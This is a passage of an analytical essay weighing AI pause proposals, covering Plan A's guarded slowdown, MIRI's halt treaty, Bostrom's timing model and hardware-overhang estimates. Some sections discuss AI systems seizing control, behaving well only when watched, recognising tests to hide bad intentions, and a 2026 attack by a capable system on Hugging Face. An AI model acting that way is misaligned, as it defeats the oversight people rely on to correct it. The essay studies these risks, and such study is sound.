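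The group's main protection against leaks is to have fewer dangerous methods. It wants most progress to come from larger training runs rather than new algorithms, because governments can destroy chips but not knowledge of an algorithm.

The group expects much of the American executive branch to oppose the policy, along with leading AI companies, which would lose their advantage over competitors. It also worries that if companies could not hide the results of safety tests, they would avoid tests that might embarrass them.

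### Doubling output every year

Under Plan A, transformative AI arrives by 2032–33, when output grows by about 85% a year. Output later doubles each year, the fastest growth governments allow. They enforce this limit by capping the computing power each country may use and letting countries trade their allowances. The share of American adults in work falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% in 2036–37.

The government replaces lost wages with a payment to every citizen. In Alexander's account, it rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for the extreme fall in prices. This 64-fold increase is hard to reconcile with the growth limit, because an economy that doubles annually would grow only fourfold in those two years. The government could pay out a much larger share of output, but part of the difference must come from how the group adjusts for falling prices and ties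 the payment to computing power. The conclusion that people would be very rich is safer than the specific amount.

The governments limit growth partly to prevent an economic arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and American output grew by 150% a year while Chinese output grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. The governments also confine the fastest AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties can monitor. Kokotajlo expects people to be materially comfortable but bewildered as old political factions and ideologies collapse and new ones form.

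The case for a timed slowdown rests on the assumption that AI would otherwise advance very fast. If it wouldn't, one Astral Codex Ten reader said, the restrictions would delay useful inventions for no reason. Alexander concedes that he is wrong about everything if the world is heading for only a few impressive gadgets in the 2040s. A government could reduce the risk of needless delay by making the strictest limits depend on measured progress, but it would then risk acting too late.

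### Guarding the experts

The systems that Plan A uses for alignment research could try to take control. One reader doubted that humans would still have a choice about handing over power after ten years with millions of human-level systems and public research. Others might add that companies failed to contain much weaker systems in 2026.

The plan assumes that people can guard AI systems up to about the level of top experts, and that alignment research will succeed within a couple of years of reaching that level. In its discussion, the AI Futures Project replies that if the first assumption is wrong, governments should pause at whatever lower level people can guard, and if the second is wrong, the pause should be longer. This makes the plan more flexible than the story suggests. But it works only if people notice that their safeguards are inadequate before a system gets past them, and Kokotajlo's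 own warning about hidden failures is a reason to doubt that they would.

He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues would halt development over a 10% risk, so they would still consider Plan A far too dangerous. But Plan A's risk should be compared with the risk that would remain under a halt, including the risk after the halt ended or collapsed. If people believe that a halt would last and that humans could make progress on alignment without stronger AI, 15% is a very high risk to accept.

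The pause might also wrong the AI systems held under it. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects that the scenario details the pause's economic cost but gives no moral account of holding minds equal to top human experts in place for several years. The scenario's proposals for treating AI systems well serve mainly to make them cooperate. Algorism does not conclude that the pause is wrong. Uncertainty about whether such systems have interests would not by itself justify setting them free, but it would be a reason to study the question before companies run millions of them.

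### Who would decide what is safe

In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such systems would be valuable, but testing them before release would be less useful for predicting how they later behave. Chinese regulators want to allow the research and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until they agree on a ban.

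In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project argues that this is only half an agreement. The two governments would see each other's research and could wreck each other's data centers, but they would have no procedure for settling disputes short of that. The critic also sees no reason to expect wise decisions from countries that decide by bargaining power. Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. He thinks even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, in which governments know much less about what companies are doing.

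Ordinary bureaucracy could cause as much trouble. One reader imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague description of a useful training dataset. Rivals copy the method while an American agency with 200 staff works through complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data center's effect on fish. Months later, researchers find signs that the method makes models more deceptive, but by then everyone uses it. The reader doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather trust governments to control chips and factories.

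The group agrees that its biggest worry about Plan A is poor decisions by governments and companies. It hopes that public scrutiny and honest AI advisers would improve them. Both might help, but the reader's agency already has good AI assistants and still fails. A halt based on a count of operations would require fewer decisions by governments and companies, but the MIRI draft still needs officials to decide which research to ban.

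Governments could also abuse the system. If nearly all AI runs in monitored data centers, and people use AI for business, politics and private advice, a government that gained access to the records would learn almost everything. The critic notes that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run without recording what users asked, one millionth of the 100 billion allowed with records. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private use, and even if companies could release new models for anyone to download. Downloadable models would help terrorists, however, so the group would have to rely more on defences against biological attacks.

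### Whether 2035 is too late

Another reader would stop general AI development as soon as possible and let the economy absorb the abilities of 2026 models over the next 50 to 100 years. Narrow uses such as drug development would continue. This reader thinks Plan A leaves too little margin before people lose control, and that most people would not want the society it creates, even if they each received $1 million a year.

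Alexander answers that people won't get to keep the world as it is. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the alternative to a cure for cancer in 2035 is an uncontrolled takeoff in the early 2030s. That is a good argument against doing nothing, but an early pause would also prevent the takeoff. Kokotajlo himself expects that AI frozen at its 2026 level would transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did, so people would still gain a lot under an early pause.

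They would give up the help of expert-level systems with alignment. The value of that help depends on how well weaker systems could do the same research, which nobody knows, and on how accurately regulators could stop at the right level. With only two months of unrestricted progress between the top experts and superintelligence, a small measurement error could take developers well past the intended stopping point. Raising the ceiling slowly makes such an error less likely, and setting it some way below the best experts would leave more room for error.

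## The case against a long pause

A halt and Plan A would both delay superintelligence by years, and some critics think that is too long. People would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. The critics also fear that alignment researchers would lose the strong models they learn from, and that governments would never give up the powers they took to enforce the pause.

### The cost to people now alive

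In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without much better medicine everyone now alive will die too, most of them within decades. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work.

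He starts with a choice between building superintelligence at once and never building it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and half of all people are younger than a little over 30, so he gives the average person about 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year. If the yearly chance of death never rose, the average remaining life would be one divided by that chance:

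1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

So even a 96% risk of extinction would leave people with a higher life expectancy than never building superintelligence. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. But much smaller gains can outweigh the risks people usually discuss. Scher and colleagues would halt development over a 10% chance of extinction, and by this measure an increase from 40 to 44.5 years would offset that risk.

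Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he does not conclude that governments should accept a 97% risk. The choice is also artificial, since developers could wait while researchers make AI safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model therefore looks for the best date. Before superintelligence, people die at a constant yearly rate m0 = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the rate drops to m1 = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls by a fixed fraction each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. (A fall of 10% a year gives r ≈ 0.105.) If developers launch after t years, the average person can expect to live

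E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

The part before the plus sign is the life that people can expect before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

or at once if it is already lower.

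Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting the first year is clearly worthwhile, because it removes five percentage points of risk while 2.5% of people die. After 9.4 years, the risk has fallen to 19%, and another year would remove only about two points, which is too little to make up for the deaths. If the risk started at 20%, it would reach 19% after eight months.

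Bostrom then allows for people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years today and the 40-year life about 18. Because these people gain less from a launch, they should usually wait longer. He also considers people for whom each extra year matters less than the one before. Here the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so a life twice as long is only about 1.7 times as good. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

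*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for different starting risks and rates of progress:

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Counting life-years only | With 3% discounting | With discounting, diminishing value and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
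| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 32 years |
| 99% | 0.1% | 58 years | 825 years | 335 years |

Long delays are best when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, researchers make most of the safety gains within a few years, and if it is very slow, people die while waiting for a small improvement. When only life-years count and research makes no progress at all, waiting would never reduce the risk, so the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, though at 99% the best choice is never to launch.

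Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die several decades from now. Using 0.8% in the formula lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. A 5% risk that fell by a tenth each year would still not justify any delay. For risks around 20%, however, the advice to wait only briefly depends on an unrealistic assumption about when people die.

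### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety researchers learn fastest just after developers build a system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. Progress slows once they have solved the easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, this system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for almost four months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The first sixteen months cut the risk nearly in half. The best pause after the system is built lasts about nine months if the risk was 20% at the outset, 1.3 years if it was 50%, and five years if it was 95%. In the 50% case, developers would still launch with about a 20% chance of killing everyone.

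If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, the best course in the 50% case would be to build it immediately, skipping the five years of slower safety progress, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks society should move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down when it can learn the most.

The rates of progress are assumptions that nobody has measured. The model also assumes that AI can do harm only after launch, so a finished system that developers are still studying poses no danger. Scher and colleagues would reject this, because they think a capable enough system might get out of control before anyone decided to release it. Plan A would also pause late, with very capable systems available for research, but it would approach that point slowly and stop short of superintelligence. Bostrom's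 paper does not distinguish sharply between human-level AI and superintelligence, so it is unclear how far into that range development should go before it slows down.

He also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the results are good and wait if they are bad, instead of setting a date in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. This favours ending a pause when a condition is met, provided that leaders act on bad results and the system does not behave well just because it recognizes a test.

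Better medicine would justify a longer pause because fewer people would die while waiting. In one scenario where the system already exists and has an 80% risk, the best pause is about six years. It would be 18 years if anti-ageing treatments had already lowered the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, and 34 if people also discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around that time, they would more likely rise than fall, since slightly less capable AI might help people make weapons or start wars. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would shrink to less than three years.

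The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that if a society gives extra weight to people who are badly off, it should choose an earlier date, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

### Future generations and consent

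The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly that Bostrom's new paper considers only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom cannot avoid responsibility for the new paper by pointing to its narrow perspective, because he chose to publish that half of the analysis first.

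The best wait depends heavily on this choice. If the aim is for humanity to survive, whoever its members are, the formula no longer counts ordinary deaths against waiting, and the downside of delay is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and a 20% risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom notes that in his 2003 work he found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

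One critic points out that the simple model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet the survivors could have descendants, so anyone who cares about future generations should consider the 97% chance of extinction even worse. Defenders can reply that killing people on purpose is different from letting a risky technology proceed, and that leaving some people dead and others almost immortal would be deeply unequal. Those replies distinguish the two cases, but they don't show that the gamble is a good one.

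Defenders of the focus on existing people add that voters and governments rarely put much weight on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is probably true, but people may still care whether humanity survives. Many want their children and grandchildren to have families of their own, or their culture to survive. Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, a calculation based only on the length and quality of life doesn't describe what they want.

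Haggstrom also asks who would consent to the operation. A heart patient can decide whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not unanimous consent, because requiring that would amount to a ban. A long pause would also impose a decision on people who had not agreed to it, including those who were dying. This is a good reason to ask the public about both courses and to treat neither as the neutral default.

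The medical gains are uncertain too. A controlled superintelligence might take a long time to reverse ageing, or its owners might not share the treatments. Less capable AI might also find many of the cures, in which case delaying only superintelligence would cause fewer deaths. Plan A would allow expert-level AI to work on medicine during its pause. Some outcomes could also be worse than death. Some readers of Bostrom's paper worry about a future in which a few people control superintelligence and everyone else lives at their mercy, which his model leaves out. The model also omits outcomes in which AI escapes human control but leaves many people alive. Bostrom considers such outcomes possible, and including them would make higher risks of misalignment tolerable by his measure.

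### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Bostrom's preference for a late pause assumes that researchers learn more from stronger systems. In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made this idea central to her case against pausing. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they watch how it fails, correct it and try again. Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align quite well.

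She compared a pause with the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory and toy examples and, in her judgement, achieved very little. The methods that later made language models more helpful, such as training them on human ratings of their answers, had arguably also made them more capable. She therefore doubted that alignment research could flourish while governments held back research on capabilities.

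Belrose also thought a pause would favour the least careful developers. If only some countries stopped, AI development would move to the others, whose governments would have a new reason to invest in it. The cautious countries would fall behind and have less influence over the development of the most powerful systems. She added that AI capabilities might jump when the pause ended, because chips would have improved in the meantime.

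Her critics replied that she was attacking a proposal few of them supported. They wanted international rules that applied to every major developer, and saw a temporary stop as at most a step towards them. Some also thought she mistook polite behaviour for alignment. Training may teach a model to play a pleasant character without giving it good goals. Methods that work on models less capable than people may also fail on more capable ones, whose work people can't check.

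No general pause followed the 2023 letter, so nobody knows how alignment research would have fared under one. Researchers did get the stronger models that Belrose wanted them to have. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach people much, while today's offer plenty to study. His view supports Belrose's argument against a pause that year, but it is a weaker reason to oppose one now, because researchers would start with far better models than GPT-4. Limits on further training would still rule out some experiments.

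Stronger models have been less reassuring than Belrose expected. She argued that training would almost certainly make a secret plan to kill people less likely, because the training algorithm can adjust every part of the network and such a plan does nothing to improve the model's answers. But training rewards only what can be measured, and a system that behaves well only while people are watching may score as highly as an honest one. Haggstrom cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that current models are starting to recognize their situation. A future system could use that ability to hide bad intentions, which would weaken the trial and correction that Belrose relied on.

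The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 supports both sides of the argument. Researchers learned from a capable system about a failure they could hardly have observed in GPT-4, and OpenAI halted some of its work the following month. But the attack hit an outside company, and nobody might be able to correct a similar failure in a much stronger system. Belrose is probably right that alignment researchers benefit from new models, but she hasn't shown that they need them as fast as commercial competition produces them, or that they have already learned what they can from the previous ones.

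The worry about careless developers depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead to work on safety, since this requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government could make its own companies wait longer, but that could drive work abroad or into its armed forces. A worldwide agreement with effective inspections would avoid much of this, but stopping development everywhere raises a different concern.

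### Whether a pause could become permanent

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies how AI might develop, argued that a pause could last indefinitely and that enforcing it would require global coercion. Every country able to build advanced AI would have to comply, because any that continued could gain enormous economic and military power. As chips and methods improved, smaller groups could build dangerous systems, so governments would have to watch more people and places to enforce the same limit.

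Bostrom suggests how a temporary pause might become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome. Leaders might agree that superintelligence should arrive one day, but decide "not today" whenever the date came. Leaders are rarely very old or ill, so each new group might have its own reasons to wait. A campaign that made superintelligence shameful would make it even harder to restart development.

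He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay in a world with many developers, but less reliably under a single international body with broad discretion over timing. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to that arrangement, since either superpower could veto an end to the halt. Its terms guard better against restarting too early than against never restarting.

Belrose shared the fear of lasting power. She estimated a 30–40% chance of tyranny if an effort to enforce a global pause succeeded, and only a 1–2% chance that failed alignment would lead to catastrophe. Given her estimate of tyranny, even someone who put the danger from AI at 10% would reject a pause, unless they thought tyranny would be much less bad than extinction or much easier to recover from. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the estimate of tyranny, which Belrose based on the belief that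 enforcement would very likely need some form of global government.

One of her critics expected something more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. Most countries still have no nuclear weapons, and no world government has emerged. This gives some reason to think inspections could work, but the treaty let five powers keep their weapons, whereas a halt would require even the strongest countries to give up the technology.

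MIRI's main reply is that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more than a pause would. The company or government that won the race might gain an advantage nobody else could challenge, or, if it couldn't control the system, no human would be in charge. Inspectors who count chips to enforce a pause would have far less power than such a winner or an uncontrolled superintelligence.

This is a strong reply to anyone who fears tyranny but would let the race continue, though it is weaker against someone who expects many developers to stay close together and keep each other in check. MIRI's plan would also ban research into better methods, which is more intrusive than inspecting chips. Officials could become responsible for policing what scientists publish or discuss, a power that is harder to enforce than data center inspections and easier to abuse. Plan A would leave researchers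 freer, at some risk to the privacy of everyone who uses AI.

Several safeguards would lower the danger. Inspectors could verify the size and purpose of a computation without reading people's messages. Courts could review the inspectors' decisions, and the inspectors' powers could expire unless legislatures renewed them. These measures would help most in countries that already have independent courts. A dictatorship could use an international agreement as an excuse for surveillance it already wanted, though many dictatorships don't need an excuse.

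### Two years or several decades

For someone who cares only about people now alive, a longer pause has to reduce the risk from superintelligence by more to be worthwhile. At the present rate, about 1.5% of people now alive would die during a two-year pause. If superintelligence would otherwise have saved their lives, and its risk was 10%, the pause would have to reduce that risk to about 8.6%. Over twenty years, roughly 15% would die, so even removing the whole 10% risk would not make up for the delay. If the risk was 50%, a twenty-year pause would only have to reduce it to about 41%. Someone who also counts future generations could accept either pause for a much smaller reduction in risk.

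Alignment researchers could spend two years productively on the models they already have. Belrose's comparison with the years before GPT-3 is more troubling for a pause of decades, because researchers might exhaust what they can learn from old models. Regular exceptions for larger experiments would solve much of this problem. Her fear about careless rivals also applies to a short pause if only the careful developers join it.

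Barnett's argument has little force against a two-year pause with a fixed end. Bostrom describes a limited version in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set period and inspectors check that the biggest AI centers are idle. This would not require searching the world for small clusters or banning research papers. The main danger would be repeated extension, which a treaty could make harder by requiring both countries to agree to each renewal. A pause lasting decades would require much broader powers, and officials would have a long time to get used to them.

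## Whether capability would jump when a cap is lifted

Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for ten years, while chipmakers keep improving their chips and data center owners keep buying them. When the cap is lifted, developers can carry out far larger training runs than the last ones before it, so AI capability might rise within months by as much as it would otherwise have risen in years. Researchers call this accumulated computing power a hardware overhang.

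A jump in capability after a cap is lifted would give alignment researchers little time to study each generation of models, and everyone else little time to get used to them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists such a jump among the ways a pause could backfire. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

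### Four premises

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from a research group that studies how AI might develop, separates assumptions that people often run together. The argument against a pause needs four of them:

1. Factories keep making chips, and better ones, while training is restricted.
2. The cap ends suddenly, or developers find a way around it.
3. Developers can quickly turn the extra computing power into more capable models.
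4. Fast progress after a pause is more dangerous than the same progress spread over the whole period.

If any of the first three is false, there is no jump. The argument also doesn't apply to every way of slowing AI. For example, a policy that made computing power more expensive would leave developers with less of it to use later.

### Ten years of chips

The size of the overhang depends on what happens to chips during the cap. A cautious estimate counts only how much more computing power the same money would buy. An older estimate from the research group Epoch AI had performance per dollar doubling every 2.3 years, or growing about 35% a year. Over ten years that gives

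1.35^10 ≈ 20

A developer who spent as much on a training run after the cap as before could therefore make it 20 times as large.

That rate now looks low. Epoch AI puts growth since 2023 at about 49% a year, or a factor of 54 over ten years. Three years of sales are a short basis for a ten-year forecast, and the range of 36% to 66% a year gives a factor of anywhere from 22 to 160. But growth also averaged about 49% a year over a longer period, from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025, which is about 37 times as cost-effective.

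The factor is much larger if people keep buying more chips as well as better ones. If the world's installed computing power doubled every six months, it would double twenty times in ten years:

2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

Current growth is slower than that. Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October 2026, its *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

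If governments restricted chip production along with training, the stock of chips would hardly change. The table compares these cases. Its last column converts each factor into years of ordinary growth, assuming the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year without a cap, about their recent rate.

| What happens to chips during the cap | Computing power after ten years | Equivalent years of ordinary growth |
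|---|---|---|
| Governments hold total computing power constant | No change | 0 |
| Performance per dollar grows 35% a year | 20 times as much for the same money | 2.0 |
| Performance per dollar grows 49% a year | 54 times as much for the same money | 2.7 |
| Buyers also keep spending what they spent in 2025 | Total stock about 100 times as large | 3.1 |
| Total stock grows 2.5 times a year | About 9,500 times as large | 6.1 |
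| Total stock grows 3.3 times a year | About 150,000 times as large | 7.9 |
| Total stock doubles every six months | About 1,050,000 times as large | 9.2 |

The answer depends on what is assumed about chips. Even in the millionfold case, training runs would grow slightly less than they would have in ten years without a cap, so the pause would still have delayed the largest runs.

The highest factors also require implausible spending. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the stock of computing power can keep multiplying by 2.5 each year only if spending rises by about 68% a year. After ten years, annual spending would be nearly 180 times as high, more than current world output. An economy that grew as fast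 as the one in Plan A might manage this, but an early halt would probably prevent such growth. For a ten-year halt, a factor between 20 and several hundred seems more plausible than a million.

A short pause is different, because current trends could easily continue for two more years. The stock would then grow by a factor of 6 to 11, equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 years of ordinary growth. If developers could use all of it at once, they would erase most of the delay from a two-year pause.

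A strict cap would also create an overhang on its first day. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling at 1/500 of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, so once the cap was lifted, developers could return to runs of that size even if nobody had made another chip. They could do larger runs by also using chips that now serve customers or run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At half their top speed, those chips would perform about 7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, about 15 times as many as that year's largest runs used.

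### How far demand for chips would fall

In 2023 one critic of the overhang argument objected that a pause would slow almost everything that drives AI progress. Companies would spend less on better chips, new factories, data centers and research, and fewer people would enter the field. The critic would expect a sharp jump after a pause that held back one input while the others kept growing. But if a pause held back all of them, developers would have to rebuild them, and some of that work can't begin until other work is finished.

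A reader replied with an estimate for a three-year pause. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, was about four times as good at running AI models as the 3090 before it. Three more generations in three years would therefore give

4^3 = 64

times as much computing power for the same money. The reader then multiplied this by 64 for better software and by 8 for larger budgets, and reached a factor of about 32,000.

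The hardware part of this estimate was far too high. Nvidia had released those two chips about two years apart, so three more generations would take roughly six years. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by a factor of only about 2.5 between early 2023 and the end of 2025, when there was no pause to reduce demand. The total stock grew much faster, at a rate of 3.3 times a year, or about 36 times over three years, but mostly because buyers spent more.

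Companies would still want chips to run existing models if training were capped. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, downloadable models, systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. The five leaders also use many of their own chips to serve customers. The cap would not restrict most of these uses.

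However, the leaders account for a growing share of demand for computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If customers bought so much computing power only because they expected better models, growth would slow once models stopped improving.

A one-time fall in demand for chips would matter less than slower growth. If a cap halved chip sales, and they then resumed growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be only about nine months behind. But if spending stopped growing, the stock of computing power after ten years would be about 100 times its present size instead of 9,500 times. Chip designers might also invest less in new products. If performance per dollar then grew by 20% a year instead of 49%, the same money would buy only about six times as much computing power after a decade as it does today.

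These effects take time. Chipmakers plan products and factories years ahead, and students are unlikely to choose another career because of a pause they expect to end soon. Falling demand would therefore limit the overhang more in a long pause than in a short one.

### Whether developers could use the chips at once

*Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of progress. In one, developers return immediately to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate and remain behind by the length of the pause. Actual progress would probably fall between the two.

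How quickly developers can catch up once they have the chips also matters for a pause by one company or country. If they can catch up immediately, a leader that pauses alone can soon recover its lead. If they can't, the leader falls behind, but there is also less reason to fear a jump when a cap is lifted. Someone who argues both that pausing alone would lose the lead and that lifting a cap would cause a jump needs to explain why catching up would be hard after the first kind of pause and easy after the second. Software might be part of the explanation, because rivals could keep their new methods secret.

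Capability might not jump straight to where it would have been without the cap, partly because developers would have less experience with large training runs. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, since some problems appear only at large scale. Better models also lead to further progress, because they bring in revenue, attract researchers and investors, generate useful data and help with research. A pause would deprive developers of some of these gains, and they couldn't buy all of them when the pause ended.

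The chips might also be too spread out for training large models when the cap is lifted. Developers usually train a large model on many chips that work closely together, but they can serve customers from many separate sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Under a cap, companies would have less reason to build such large sites. Once it was lifted, they might need months or years to bring a large, scattered stock of chips together into a few training clusters, unless they had learned to train well across distant sites.

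Once a new model existed, though, the accumulated chips would let its developer run many copies immediately. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needed only about eight to run. On those figures, the training cluster alone could run 1,250 copies. After a long pause, a new model could therefore spread through the economy, or do research, on a much larger scale than its predecessors did at first.

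### Overhang in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for technologies that some outside event held back while an important input kept improving, and that then progressed unusually fast. It uses several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and one with 21 case studies of technological progress. The researcher searched the graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then a burst of growth back to the old trend, and investigated the causes. The search also covered technologies that governments had banned and later permitted again.

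The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. During the war, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, so developers of a more important technology might have adopted the new engines sooner.

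The graph for optical cables looked even more like an overhang, but nothing outside the technology had caused the pause. The next generation of cables would not work until engineers made three changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists found new designs.

Prohibition seemed a promising historical comparison because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing improved. The researcher found no usable data on costs. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in production costs, although habits and taxes could have reduced drinking even if costs fell.

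Nuclear power is a similar case. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules made them much more expensive to build. Supporters of nuclear power say lighter rules could cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't expect costs to drop immediately to the level they would have reached if the old trend had continued for sixty more years.

A reader then suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the construction of new battleships, while engineers kept improving aircraft. After the limits lapsed, the United States built a huge fleet for the Second World War. The reader counted each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, and by that count American carrier strength rose more than eightfold, from 7.3 to 61.2.

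The researcher found a possible overhang in total naval tonnage for the United States, perhaps one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. But the data mixed warships with support vessels, and some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The war also explains most of the American increase, because the country would have built many ships in any war with Japan. Still, a pause on AI might end in a similar way if governments abandoned a cap during a crisis and sharply raised spending just as developers gained access to better chips.

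AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is possible, but that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. It suggests several reasons why clear cases of overhang are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. For example, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974. They resumed most of the work after a conference at Asilomar the next year, but under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the suspension. A ban may also drive away investors and talented people, and it reduces demand for the technology's inputs.

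The point about investors is weaker for AI now than it was in 2023. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year by early 2026, so the industry would not depend only on investors' hopes if training were capped.

Another weakness of the historical search is that it doesn't count how many technologies were paused from outside while their main input kept improving. If there were only a handful, one partial match is not obviously a low rate. Some critics add that AI differs from most technologies because computing power is a separate input that keeps getting cheaper, and developers can use more of it with existing methods. They point out that researchers have often set records soon after better hardware let them try larger experiments.

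The land speed case supports both sides. Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts did not slow engine development. But AI training is a substantial part of the market for AI chips, so a cap would resemble the racing case only if other customers kept paying for better chips.

### Whether a jump would be worse than no pause

Even if capability jumped when the cap was lifted, the pause would not necessarily have been a mistake. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during those ten years, the pause would have postponed the danger and given researchers time to prepare. The overhang argument against a pause holds only if the harm from the jump outweighs that benefit.

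*Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of no progress followed by a jump to the same level. Time is probably more useful near the dangerous level of capability, when researchers have stronger models to study and governments can see the danger more clearly. Anyone who agrees with Belrose that alignment research depends on such models has the most reason to worry about a jump.

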